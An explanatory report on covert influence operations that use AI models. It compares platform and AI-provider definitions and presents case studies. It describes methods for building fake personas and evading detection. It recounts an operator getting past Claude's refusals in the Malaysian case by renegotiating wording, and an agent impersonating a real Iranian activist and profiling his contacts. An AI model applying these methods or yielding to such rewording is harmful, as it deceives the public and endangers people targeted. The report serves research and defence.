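# Covert influence operations that use AI, and the AI providers' rules against them

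## Who takes part in a covert influence operation, and how it works

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or politics while concealing who runs, pays for or coordinates it. These operations are run by governments, domestic political operators, movements in exile, and private firms that sell the work to clients, which investigators call influence for hire. The usual means are fake social media accounts, news sites with invented reporters, and undisclosed sponsorship, where somebody pays for or directs a message without the audience knowing. Operators now use AI models for part of the writing, translating and planning. As a result, the companies that provide access to the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have become a main source of information on how the operations work. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, described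 nine operations aimed at audiences on six continents.

Concealment separates these operations from other kinds of persuasion. The Russian broadcaster RT makes propaganda under its own name, and viewers can find out who funds it. A party that buys advertisements and asks its volunteers to repeat a slogan is campaigning. Someone who passes on a false rumour, believing it, is not acting for an organiser. A covert operation doesn't need false claims. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, linking to genuine news reports. A government can work openly and covertly at the same time. François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) gives the example of Baltnews, a news network that passed for independent while the Kremlin controlled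 it. Platforms and researchers still disagree about exactly how to distinguish covert operations from other persuasion.

### From troll farms to the first AI reports

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, made the practice famous by having its staff pose as Americans on social media around the 2016 US presidential election. An account whose user pretends to be a different, usually invented, person is a sockpuppet. The invented identity, with its name, picture, biography and opinions, is a persona. An office that pays people to run sockpuppets is a troll farm.

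Others took part for money. In a 2022 Carnegie Endowment collection on investigative methods, Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described entrepreneurs in Veles, North Macedonia, who built Facebook groups and websites about the 2016 election as a business. Wallis's team also studied 940 accounts that Twitter had attributed to the Chinese state in 2019. Many had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment, then switched at the same time to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. The team suspected that a proxy for the Chinese government had bought the accounts second-hand. The Oxford Internet Institute estimated spending on disinformation for hire at $60 million between 2009 and 2020. This is probably an undercount, since buyers have good reason to hide the contracts.

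Covert influence operations therefore already had staff, accounts and customers when they began using generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. In May 2024 OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) gave the first AI provider's account of this use, covering five operations that the company had stopped in three months. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024), the Chinese network Spamouflage used the tools to debug code and write posts in four languages, and the Iranian International Union of Virtual Media used them to write and translate long articles, among other uses. OpenAI's report also covered an Israeli company, STOIC. Neither Spamouflage nor the Iranian network was new, and François had cited the Iranian one in 2019. All five operations used AI but none relied on it alone,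 according to The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says*, and OpenAI saw no meaningful gain in audience from its tools.

### The chain from sponsor to audience

One of the five, the Russian operation Doppelganger, is unusually well documented, because a government has described it as well as a provider.

The sponsor of an operation sets its aim and pays for it. In 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 internet domains and alleged that the Russian Presidential Administration, in particular its first deputy chief of staff Sergei Kiriyenko, directed the Doppelganger operation to weaken support for Ukraine and sway voters in the United States and elsewhere. Operators guard the sponsor's identity closely, and a government with investigative powers has the best chance of finding it. The American investigators had obtained the perpetrators' strategy notes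 and project proposals, and they identified payments for the operation's online infrastructure. AI providers seldom manage to identify the sponsor. Anthropic traced some 70 fabricated news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not establish which customers had ordered the articles.

Sponsors often work through a contractor. For Doppelganger, the Justice Department named three Russian companies: Social Design Agency, Structura and ANO Dialog. Using a contractor makes it easier for the sponsor to deny involvement, and the contractor's ordinary business can serve as cover. In two of Anthropic's nine cases, an advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its commercial work.

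The operators are the people who write, translate and post. They hide their location, language and employer, but an AI provider sees more of this than anyone else outside the operation. Axios reported that Doppelganger's operators used OpenAI's models to translate articles, write headlines and turn news stories into Facebook posts. The people behind the accounts that complained about data centres gave OpenAI information that readers of their finished posts on X could not have learned. They wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, asked for comments in the voice of Americans, and had ChatGPT polish internal work reports on how to build lasting, believable accounts. OpenAI judged from this that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

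The public sees a persona or a false front, which is an outlet, think tank or organisation that looks independent but is secretly run by the operators. Doppelganger used web addresses that imitated those of real newspapers (washingtonpost.pm for washingtonpost.com) to publish Russian government messages as news. It also invented outlets, such as Recent Reliable News. AI may account for only a small part of a false front. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting it, but the articles on its website came from other sources. OpenAI sampled 36 of these articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere.

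Doppelganger used paid advertisements, influencers and sockpuppets to bring readers to its sites. The sockpuppets posed as local citizens and posted links in comments. All of this passes through platforms, the services on which content reaches an audience, such as X, Facebook or Telegram. A platform can see details about an account, including when it was created and which internet address its user logs in from. Twitter linked some of the accounts that Wallis studied to addresses in mainland China for which the state had unblocked Twitter. Occasionally the public can see some of these details too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Facebook pages that claimed to be Argentinian news outlets but whose administrators were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, according to Facebook's transparency settings.

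The audience sees only the content and the persona, not the rest of the chain behind them. Platforms can count views and replies, but AI providers mostly cannot. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot directly observe an operation once it goes live, and then depends on public research and data from other companies. Investigators therefore have to reconstruct the chain from information that different institutions hold. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project for tracking disinformation, recommends mapping the whole supply chain in this way, and says the main difficulty is cooperation, since public authorities and private companies work under different mandates.

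### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a provider sees also depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and customers send it prompts through a website or a programming interface. The provider can examine the exchange, refuse the request or close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers the model learned in training. People who run it on their own machines need no account, and the company that made it never sees their prompts.

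In October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports from this user described locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. Because the user came back to a hosted model for editing, OpenAI found out that the campaign had started.

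Operators sometimes take the less private route. The people behind the data-centre accounts used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach an American model that OpenAI does not offer in China. OpenAI could not say why they had chosen it over a Chinese model.

### The Breakout Scale

An elaborate operation may reach almost nobody. Investigators measure how far content has spread beyond the accounts that planted it using six categories from Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020). Nimmo developed the scale further in the Carnegie Endowment collection, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now rate operations with it. The category depends on how many communities the content has reached and on how many platforms. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. "Platform" on this scale also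 includes traditional media and the public statements of celebrities.

| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that retweet only each other |
| Two | One community across several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly unnoticed |
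| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its posts |
| Four | Mainstream media, which report it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts |
| Five | Celebrities or prominent politicians, who repeat it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
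| Six | A concrete effect on policy, diplomacy or events, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had staged |

A newspaper can lift an operation into Category Four without endorsing its claim, because readers learn of the claim either way. Nimmo ranks an operation higher still if a celebrity mentions the claim, because a candidate's remark sets off coverage in many outlets at once and a pop star reaches people who follow no news. In 2020, Nimmo's top category also included any call for violence. The later version excludes vague threats and requires signs that the operators mean to cause a specific effect and are able to.

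A single rating can mislead when an operation runs for a long time. Spamouflage was usually in Category Two, and only its own accounts shared its videos. But it briefly reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos about the pandemic in the United States to 1.7 million followers.

The scale measures only potential impact, since content that millions of people see may still fail to persuade anyone. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that it is also poorly suited to operations that succeed without wide exposure, and cites an influence-for-hire network that Anthropic reported in April 2025. Anthropic had concluded from that case that the field needed an additional measure for operations that build relationships and become part of communities.

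### Actor, behaviour and content

Investigators usually describe an operation by the actor behind it, the behaviour of its accounts, and the content they publish. François set out this division for regulators, who François thought gave content too much weight. One of François's examples is a hoax from 11 September 2014, when a number of Twitter accounts spread news of a toxic chemical leak in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, backed it with videos and a website, and urged people to take shelter. Officials soon established that the content was false. It became clear only later that the accounts had acted together to imitate a spreading local panic, and platforms and the US government took several more years to name the Internet Research Agency as the actor.

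That order of discovery is one reason investigators judge mainly by behaviour. If they had to identify the actor first, they would often act too late. Content is also a poor basis for judgement, because much of it is lawful opinion and some of it is true. According to Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC*, the Transatlantic High Level Working Group, for which François wrote, warned that much so-called fake news may be protected speech. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it had acted on "their behavior, not the content they posted". The people behind them had worked together and used fake accounts to misrepresent themselves. Facebook calls this coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning that accounts or pages work together while misleading people about who they are or who controls them.

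European institutions have this preference partly for political reasons. EU DisinfoLab (2023), a research organisation, attributed it to the European Commission's difficulty in judging political content and its caution about actors. The only actors the Commission addressed at the time were Russia and China.

Content also explains little about an operation's success. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under six different accounts. One posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers drew over 150,000 views, while another posted by an account with 827 followers drew 57.

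When platforms judge by behaviour, outsiders can hardly check their decisions, because the platforms hold nearly all the relevant data. François raised this problem in 2019. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* that viral trends and memes produce aligned activity without any organiser, so similar posts do not by themselves prove deception.

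A provider may have better evidence of intent, because it can read the user's instructions as well as the resulting posts. In Kenya, one Claude user asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising the energy minister, and told the model to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comment. This is astroturfing, the presentation of an organised campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary people. Anthropic found that the user had used the same template, word for word, to market retail brands. Any one of the political tweets could have come from a sincere admirer of the minister, but the instructions showed that the user meant to deceive readers.

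## What counts as coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Facebook, now Meta, introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in 2018 and has rewritten its definition several times since. Other platforms, AI providers and the European Union have their own terms for much the same activity. A definition may require that several accounts or people act together, that they deceive others about who they are or who controls them, or that they pursue a particular purpose, such as swaying political debate. Few definitions require all three.

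### Facebook's definition and its revisions

François and douek (2021) recount in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* that before the 2016 US election the large platforms generally had no clear policies against covert influence operations and no teams formally in charge of preventing them. Facebook based its first removals on who controlled the accounts. In April 2018 it took down a set of pages and accounts solely because the Internet Research Agency controlled them, as Facebook's security chief wrote at the time. Such a rule works only against an organisation the platform has already identified.

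By that summer Facebook had a more general rule. Nathaniel Gleicher, then its head of cybersecurity policy, announced in *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Gleicher, 2018) that the company had removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. That December, Gleicher (2018) explained the term in a short video. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, quote the video's central sentence, which describes pages or people cooperating "to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". This definition is broad enough to include spammers, who also hide what they are doing.

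*How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) sets out different penalties for lesser and more serious cases. For spam or fake engagement, Facebook might issue a warning, show the posts to fewer people or remove them. If fake accounts were central to a campaign, it would remove every account directly involved, including the real ones. If a government or a foreign actor was behind the campaign, it would also remove everything else the people and organisations responsible had on the platform.

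Facebook then added purpose to its definition. In 2021 it described influence operations as joint attempts to "manipulate or corrupt public debate" for a strategic goal, according to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021). By 2022 its policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour also mentioned influencing public debate, and one version required operators to "primarily seek" to manipulate it.

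Meta has since dropped that requirement. Its current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines inauthentic behaviour as deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups controlled by the same person or people. The coordinated kind is "particularly sophisticated", with false identities at its centre and operators who use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. A network with purely commercial aims can therefore qualify again. The policy has become narrower in other respects. Earlier versions banned misleading people about how popular a post was or who owned a page, while the current list includes only deception about the identity or origin of an audience or of whoever an account represents. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that Meta enforces the rule against both domestic and foreign networks, whatever their accounts post.

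### What other companies and the EU require

X's *Authenticity* (2025) bans "coordinated inauthentic activity that artificially influences conversations or disrupts X", whether or not the aim is political. One person may not use several accounts to push the same hashtag or post near-identical text, and users may not trade or pay for likes and reposts. Accounts must be genuine about their popularity as well as their source and identity, so X still bans deception about popularity, which Meta's current policy leaves out.

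In a document on protecting Canadian elections, Google describes "coordinated deceptive operations" that covertly influence online messaging. Its regular bulletins mostly list results. One entry in *TAG Bulletin* (2025) covers 382 YouTube channels linked to a Russian consulting firm. The channels shared content in Russian that supported Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. Google doesn't say in the entry whether any of the content was false.

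The EU's diplomatic service uses the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI) for a pattern of mostly legal behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and that threatens or could harm a society's values, procedures and political processes. The actors may or may not be states. They need not hide who they are, so a state broadcaster working under its own name can take part.

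OpenAI and Anthropic define influence operations mainly by their purpose. OpenAI's 2024 report described covert influence operations as attempts to sway what the public thinks, or how politics turns out, while hiding who is responsible or what they really want. An attempt by one person working alone could meet that description. Anthropic defines influence operations as efforts to manipulate the information environment with the intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence people, "typically" while concealing the origin, sponsorship or coordination.

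The word "typically" lets Anthropic include cases that Meta's definition would exclude. One of its nine cases concerns people who used Claude to produce material for Russian state media, including an employee of a state-owned outlet who wrote tickers, captions and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts. A caption on an openly state-owned channel involves no fake account. Other users in the same case hid the origin of their material by passing Russian claims through a chain of outlets so that the claims seemed independently confirmed.

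| Definition | Must several accounts or people act together? | Must they deceive others about identity or control? | Must they have a particular purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Yes | Yes, or about what they are doing | No |
| Meta, about 2022 | Yes | Yes, with fake accounts central | Yes, to manipulate public debate |
| Meta, current | Yes, under common control | Yes, with false identities central | No, beyond deceiving users or Meta, or evading its rules |
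| X | Yes | Usually; false popularity also counts | Yes, to influence conversations artificially or disrupt X |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes, to influence online messaging |
| EU (FIMI) | Yes | No, but the behaviour must be manipulative | No stated aim, but political or social harm must be possible |
| OpenAI | No | Yes, or about intentions | Yes, to sway opinion or political outcomes |
| Anthropic | No | Typically | Yes, to manipulate the information environment |

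None of these definitions depends on whether the content is false. Anthropic's comes closest because it includes the word "distort", but it lists distortion as an alternative to covert influence, so an operation that published only true statements could still qualify. X's policy also bans misleading images and videos, but as a separate offence that a single account can commit.

### The Kenyan tweets

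Anthropic calls its Kenyan case a domestic campaign of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The user supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags for each batch of 50 tweets, and in several sessions Claude delivered the tweets in a small tool with a button for copying them all. Some tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 general election. Anthropic began investigating after OpenAI tipped it off about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service.

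The evidence for coordination comes from X, where Anthropic found clusters of accounts promoting the same messages. A batch of 50 posts doesn't establish coordination, because one person could publish all of them under one name. Anthropic describes the network as a mixture of fake accounts and local influencers. Most definitions would cover the whole network. Meta's current definition would cover the fake accounts if the same people controlled them, but not influencers posting from their own accounts, even if they were paid.

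The best evidence of deception is the user's instruction to make the posts look spontaneous, but it doesn't show that anyone used a false identity. From the prompts alone, Anthropic could not have ruled out that 50 real supporters were waiting to post the tweets. The case fits Meta's definition because of the fake accounts on X.

The purpose is harder to determine, because the user ran the same template for retail brands under a marketing persona. In one instance, Claude turned a promotional message into tweets that looked organic, with a link in every fifth one. If fake accounts also posted these tweets, the activity would meet Facebook's 2018 definition and break X's rules. It would not meet OpenAI's definition or Meta's from about 2022, because selling a product is not an attempt to manipulate public debate. The political tweets meet those two definitions even if the user wrote them only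 for a fee.

The shared template suggests a marketing business with several clients, which fits a pattern Anthropic describes as common in Kenya, where agencies pay local influencers to promote narratives. The template doesn't show whether there was a political client, or who it was. Anthropic considers it plausible that the operation was aligned with the ruling coalition, but found no evidence of government involvement. The EU's concept would not apply, because the operation appears to have been entirely Kenyan. The classification doesn't depend on whether Wandayi really stopped the price rise.

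### Letters, campaign apps, second accounts and ghostwriters

When a trade union gives its members a letter to copy and send to their representatives, the members act together and their letters are identical, but nobody is pretending to be someone else. Rogers and Righetti mention animal rights groups that do something similar online, where activists receive instructions through a mailing list and flood a chosen page with the same message. Software that looks for coordination will flag these activists. X explicitly allows people to coordinate authentically in support of a cause, although it treats repeated posting of near-identical text as spam. A member who posts the union's letter once is probably within X's rules, but posting it forty times would break them. If union officials sent the letters in the names of members who had never seen them, the campaign would become deceptive.

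AI makes a harder version of this case possible. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes a partisan app that asks five thousand users to post about a tax bill and gives each one a different caption, which AI has written to suit that person's background and tone. The users post the captions from their own accounts. Kunst and colleagues call this "cyborg propaganda", a case where "identity is authentic, while articulation is synthetic". The organiser can watch which posts do well and adjust the next instruction.

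Commercial tools already do part of this. Kunst and colleagues cite investigative reporting on LogiVote, a platform that writes a unique comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. For some other tools, they rely on promotional material, which they treat as evidence of what vendors offer rather than of how customers have used the tools.

The users of such an app act together, usually for a political purpose. They don't deceive anyone about who they are, but readers don't know that a central organiser chose the subject and an AI model supplied the words. Gleicher's 2018 phrase about misleading others over "what they're doing" might have covered this. Meta's current definition does not, because there are no false identities and no single person controls the accounts. Kunst and colleagues argue that cyborg propaganda is specifically engineered to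 operate in this gap. The tools they describe do fit it, but a vendor could also want varied captions because they read better than a slogan repeated five thousand times.

Kunst and colleagues weigh two interpretations. In the first, the app is a kind of union for influence, letting ordinary people pool their voices against political and economic elites whom the platforms' algorithms already favour. In the second, it turns citizens into "cognitive proxies" who lend their names to somebody else's hidden instructions. The better interpretation depends partly on whether users read the captions and agree with them. But even if every user is sincere, readers can mistake one organiser's decision for thousands of separate ones. The union's identical letters at least let a recipient guess that someone organised them. A visible note naming the campaign would tell readers the same about the app's posts.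 Kunst and colleagues also propose regulating the companies behind such tools as political action committees, which would bring disclosure duties.

An anonymous dissident with two accounts hides an identity but doesn't necessarily deceive anyone about how many people share the dissident's views. X lets a person have up to ten accounts, including pseudonymous ones alongside a personal one, if they serve different purposes. A dissident could discuss football on one and the government on the other. X's rules forbid using the second account to boost the first, and if the dissident used it to praise the first while posing as an independent reader, it would be a sockpuppet. Facebook banned multiple accounts altogether for several years.

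Meta's current definition is less likely to cover the dissident, because it requires particularly sophisticated behaviour. But it also refers to adversarial methods, which could include the dissident's precautions, since someone hiding from the police may take many of the same steps as someone hiding from a platform. The AI providers' definitions don't require coordination, so they could cover a person acting alone. A dissident who writes under a false name to change people's minds is arguably influencing them covertly, so whether a provider's rules prohibit this depends on what it counts as manipulation.

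A politician's ghostwriter is an easier case because the politician adopts the words and the audience knows whom to hold responsible. X also allows social media managers to run accounts on behalf of others. Ghostwriting becomes deceptive when it conceals whose message the speaker is delivering. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user whom the company linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates had Claude write testimony on Sudan for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. The user made sure neither speech mentioned the UAE and presented the speakers as independent local witnesses. Both speakers were real people, so checking only for false identities would have missed the deception.

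### The objection that the concept is vague

In 2020 the legal scholar evelyn douek argued that defining coordination and inauthenticity is "far from a value-free judgment call" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?*, 2020). Almost everyone who posts online tries to please the algorithm to some extent, and people coordinate to different degrees. Because there is no natural cut-off, douek expected actors of all kinds to exploit the ambiguity. ISD's *Hoodwinked* (2020) described Facebook's policy as "still somewhat cloaked in mystery". Facebook's own *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020) acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour. In less serious cases, Facebook enforced its rules through protocols that it reviewed and approved internally.

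Rogers and Righetti found such a grey area in Facebook data. They looked for pages and groups that repeatedly shared the same links within a minute of one another, and found 19 highly coordinated networks. One was a Czech influence operation whose pages concealed who ran them, but it shared links in the same pattern as ordinary media groups. Another consisted of pages with grassroots-sounding names that all promoted the Daily Wire, a conservative American media company. These pages identified themselves but did not disclose their connection to the company.

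Rogers and Righetti conclude that Meta now leaves alone some networks it would once have removed, because it has shifted its attention from people and organisations in general to "adversarial" actors. The current policy only partly supports their reading. Its introduction refers to adversarial threat actors, but the rule itself requires adversarial methods. Meta does not explain in either place what would make a partisan publisher adversarial, so its staff decide.

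The changes also cause trouble for researchers. Di Marco and colleagues (2026) attribute to Meta a definition that it has since replaced. When discussing their data on the 2019 British election, they avoid the word "inauthentic" and refer only to coordinated behaviour, because they could not tell from the data whether the accounts were authentic.

Facebook argued for judging behaviour rather than content because most of what manipulation campaigns share "isn't provably false", as Gleicher wrote in 2019. A company that judged the content would have to decide which political opinions to allow. A behavioural rule treats praise and criticism of a Kenyan minister the same way, and bars either only when it comes from a network of invented people.

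This is a good answer to the charge that the definition itself favours certain opinions. It doesn't address selective enforcement, since a company can apply a neutral rule mainly to the networks it chooses to investigate. Political fashion also affects how others judge the results. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* discusses a recent removal by X that included 200 accounts posting about American AI and energy policy. The removal won praise as a shift towards exposing propaganda, although Twitter had done the same for years before it became X.

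Outsiders can check for selective enforcement only if companies publish what they remove and why. François and douek found that reporting on influence operations was among the most open parts of content moderation, with companies regularly publishing reports and sharing some of the underlying data. They also found that companies invested less in this reporting as the pressure after 2016 faded. By 2021, TikTok had adopted Facebook's term in its own policy but did not publish regular reports.

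## How fake personas are made and run

Meta's current definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour requires false identities. To be believable, a fake persona needs a face, a past and a recognisable writing style, and it has to answer when people reply. Operators who run many personas also need a way to direct them all and have them promote one another. In troll farms, employees did nearly all of this work. AI models now do much of it, though people still choose the aims and often check the results.

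### The parts of a persona network

According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Chinese state-backed accounts that posted about the 2019 Hong Kong protests often used stock photos as profile pictures, which made them easy to spot. An AI-generated face has no original for an investigator to find. Many of the 250 or more accounts that promoted LKM Company's fabricated news sites had such faces, but most of the accounts were created in the same two months, which is a sign of a network. Text models can supply the rest of the identity. In June 2026 Anthropic banned a user who was generating posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas on both sides of Iranian politics. It also found more than 255 synthetic accounts, apparently kept for later use.

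Because an account with no history looks suspicious, some operators bought old accounts, as the people behind the 2019 Hong Kong posts on Twitter probably did. Others built up a history by hand, which AI models make easier because they can produce months of harmless posts. Before Taiwan's local elections on 28 November 2026, *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan* (Barnes, 2026) reported on fake accounts that first posted about food, animals and celebrities, or shared sexually suggestive pictures. *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (Webindia123, 2026) gives more of the findings, which came from Vanderbilt University and the Taiwanese non-profit Doublethink Lab. Some accounts spent months posting provocative AI-generated images on Instagram, then introduced politics on Threads as the vote approached. Others combined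 AI images with text written by people, and some posted during business hours, which suggests that employees ran them.

Taiwanese officials described similar behaviour in nearly 2,700 Threads accounts they reported to Meta, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). One official said the accounts often posed as ordinary Taiwanese people interested in fortune-telling, then one day attacked the government and announced that they would not vote. Meta removed the accounts but disputed part of this description, saying that none had posted about the election and most had no followers. A government report suggests the accounts were made hurriedly and with little effort, since 2,400 of them fell into 27 clusters with similar names and different numbers, and 74 per cent gave China as their location. But Doublethink Lab counted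 more than 25 million views for posts from 100 other suspected accounts, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026).

The work of giving each persona its own voice used to limit the size of a campaign. Kunst and colleagues explain that an organiser who wanted thousands of posts had to hand out templates, and software could easily flag the identical text. A model can phrase one message in thousands of ways. Operators also ask the model to disguise that the text is AI-written. A Russian-speaking user who ran a radio operation in the Central African Republic told Claude to drop the formatting habits typical of AI text. Even so, operators make mistakes. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a post on a Chinese content farm that still contained a line from the prompt, with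 instructions to rewrite an article for Taiwanese readers in Traditional Chinese and keep it to 500 words. Somebody deleted the line within two minutes, but researchers found it in the post's editing history.

Older bots were weakest at conversation. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes them as repetitive and brittle, and human operators as more plausible but slow and expensive. A model can keep up a conversation even in a language the operator doesn't speak. One user, whom Anthropic linked to the interests of Chinese state security, knew no Arabic but had Claude draft messages in Syrian dialect and translate the replies as they arrived. The user was trying to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, which is espionage, but a persona that argues about politics needs the same skill. In a field experiment, researchers had AI-written personas argue with Reddit users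 who did not know they were taking part.

AI seems to have changed mutual amplification least. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual methods of past campaigns, such as posting at the same moment, flooding a hashtag and re-sharing one another's posts in rings. Recent operations use them too. On 4 June 2026, accounts in the network that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates posted near-identical graphics under a single hashtag.

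Somebody also has to assign topics, track the accounts and report results to the client. Troll farms had managers for this. An operator can now ask a coding model to write the management software, as a Turkish vendor did for an election platform in Malaysia.

### The Malaysian election platform

Anthropic traced the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it as a service. The company passed it off as a tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation. In its own documentation, the operator called the platform a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

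The operator used Claude to build a targeting system from census data, election data and millions of voter records. The system covered all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and concentrated on the sensitive subjects of race, religion and royalty. A second part of the platform managed more than 1,000 fake accounts on X. It ran each account for a warm-up period before deployment so that the account would look real, and regularly changed technical details that might have exposed it.

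The operator used the coding tool Claude Code to build dashboards that tracked the likes and views the accounts produced for each target. A customer could set the total number of artificial views a target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the sitting prime minister's account. The dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for another senior official. These numbers come from the operator's own software and nobody has verified them, and a vendor has an obvious reason to show customers large numbers.

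The platform also supplied material for the accounts to share. It ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, and the operator had Claude work on dossiers containing invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude looked for evidence of the allegations and found none. It refused some requests after identifying one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that evoked a psychological operation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability.

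Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale because it found no sign that real communities had taken up the material. The operation was also new; its operators had registered the Malaysia Pulse domain only in May 2026, and the linked YouTube channel had one video. They sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. Anthropic doesn't name any paying customer, and the request for views doesn't show that the prime minister or anyone close to him ordered them. Anthropic also gives no example of a message written for one constituency, so the voter data may have been more useful for selling the platform than for persuading voters.

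### The agent that imitated an activist

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, usually called the MEK, is an exiled group that opposes both the Islamic Republic and the monarchists. Its political front is the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). Anthropic linked the two organisations to a network whose members shared an AI agent named Viktor, which ran on Claude. An agent is a model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out a series of steps by itself.

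One operator had the agent clone a real activist's personal Telegram account and told it in Persian that it was now that person. The agent read about 8,400 of the man's posts to copy his style. The operator then used the agent to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, they did not realise that an AI was involved. Anthropic calls the account "AI-assisted", so it is unclear how often a person read the messages before they were sent.

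An operator who imitates a real person doesn't have to build a history for the persona. The activist's contacts already had reasons to trust him, and the network used some of what they wrote as intelligence. It analysed 51,944 archived messages from the conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. It also collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted individuals by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Such a list would endanger the people on it if the Iranian authorities obtained it. On one occasion, the impersonation accounts sent a made-up breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

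The same network also animated AI-generated figures, gave them Persian voices and styled them as average Iranians to promote the ten-point plan of Maryam Rajavi, the NCRI's president. An automated system ran groups of Instagram accounts on coordinated schedules and adapted the posts to different audiences. The first posts avoided naming the MEK, so that its messages would look like neutral news. Much of the output replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the group's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom".

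Despite this automation, the network had a conventional staff. A committee approved material, correctors passed drafts to managers, and the operators repeatedly wrote "per our contract". At least four of the people involved worked for official NCRI media. Anthropic thinks the network was probably centrally directed but could not verify how much control there was. It rated the operation Category Two because the material went out through the NCRI's own media and amplifier accounts. It could not confirm how much genuine engagement those accounts drew.

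### Persistent instruction files

A language model normally begins each session with no memory of earlier ones, so operators keep standing instructions in a text file that their software gives the model each time. The file may contain the campaign's aims, approved sources, banned words and rules for avoiding detection. Anthropic found operators reusing such files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

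In the UAE-linked case, the file gave the model itself a persona, "Deadshot", whose mission was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The file also named the senior officials who were to receive the work. In the MEK-linked network, each workspace on the shared platform had its own memory files, which the operators kept adding to. One operator loaded the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for others to reuse. The agent could then keep producing content without a person directing each session.

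A troll farm kept its message consistent by training employees and checking their work, so the employees usually had to know their supervisors and often one another. If operators instead give their AI models the same file of instructions, two of them in different countries can produce posts with the same slogans, sources and omissions without knowing that the other exists. An operator who is caught can therefore reveal little about the rest. Operators also become easier to replace, and Anthropic found one who was preparing a course to teach the method.

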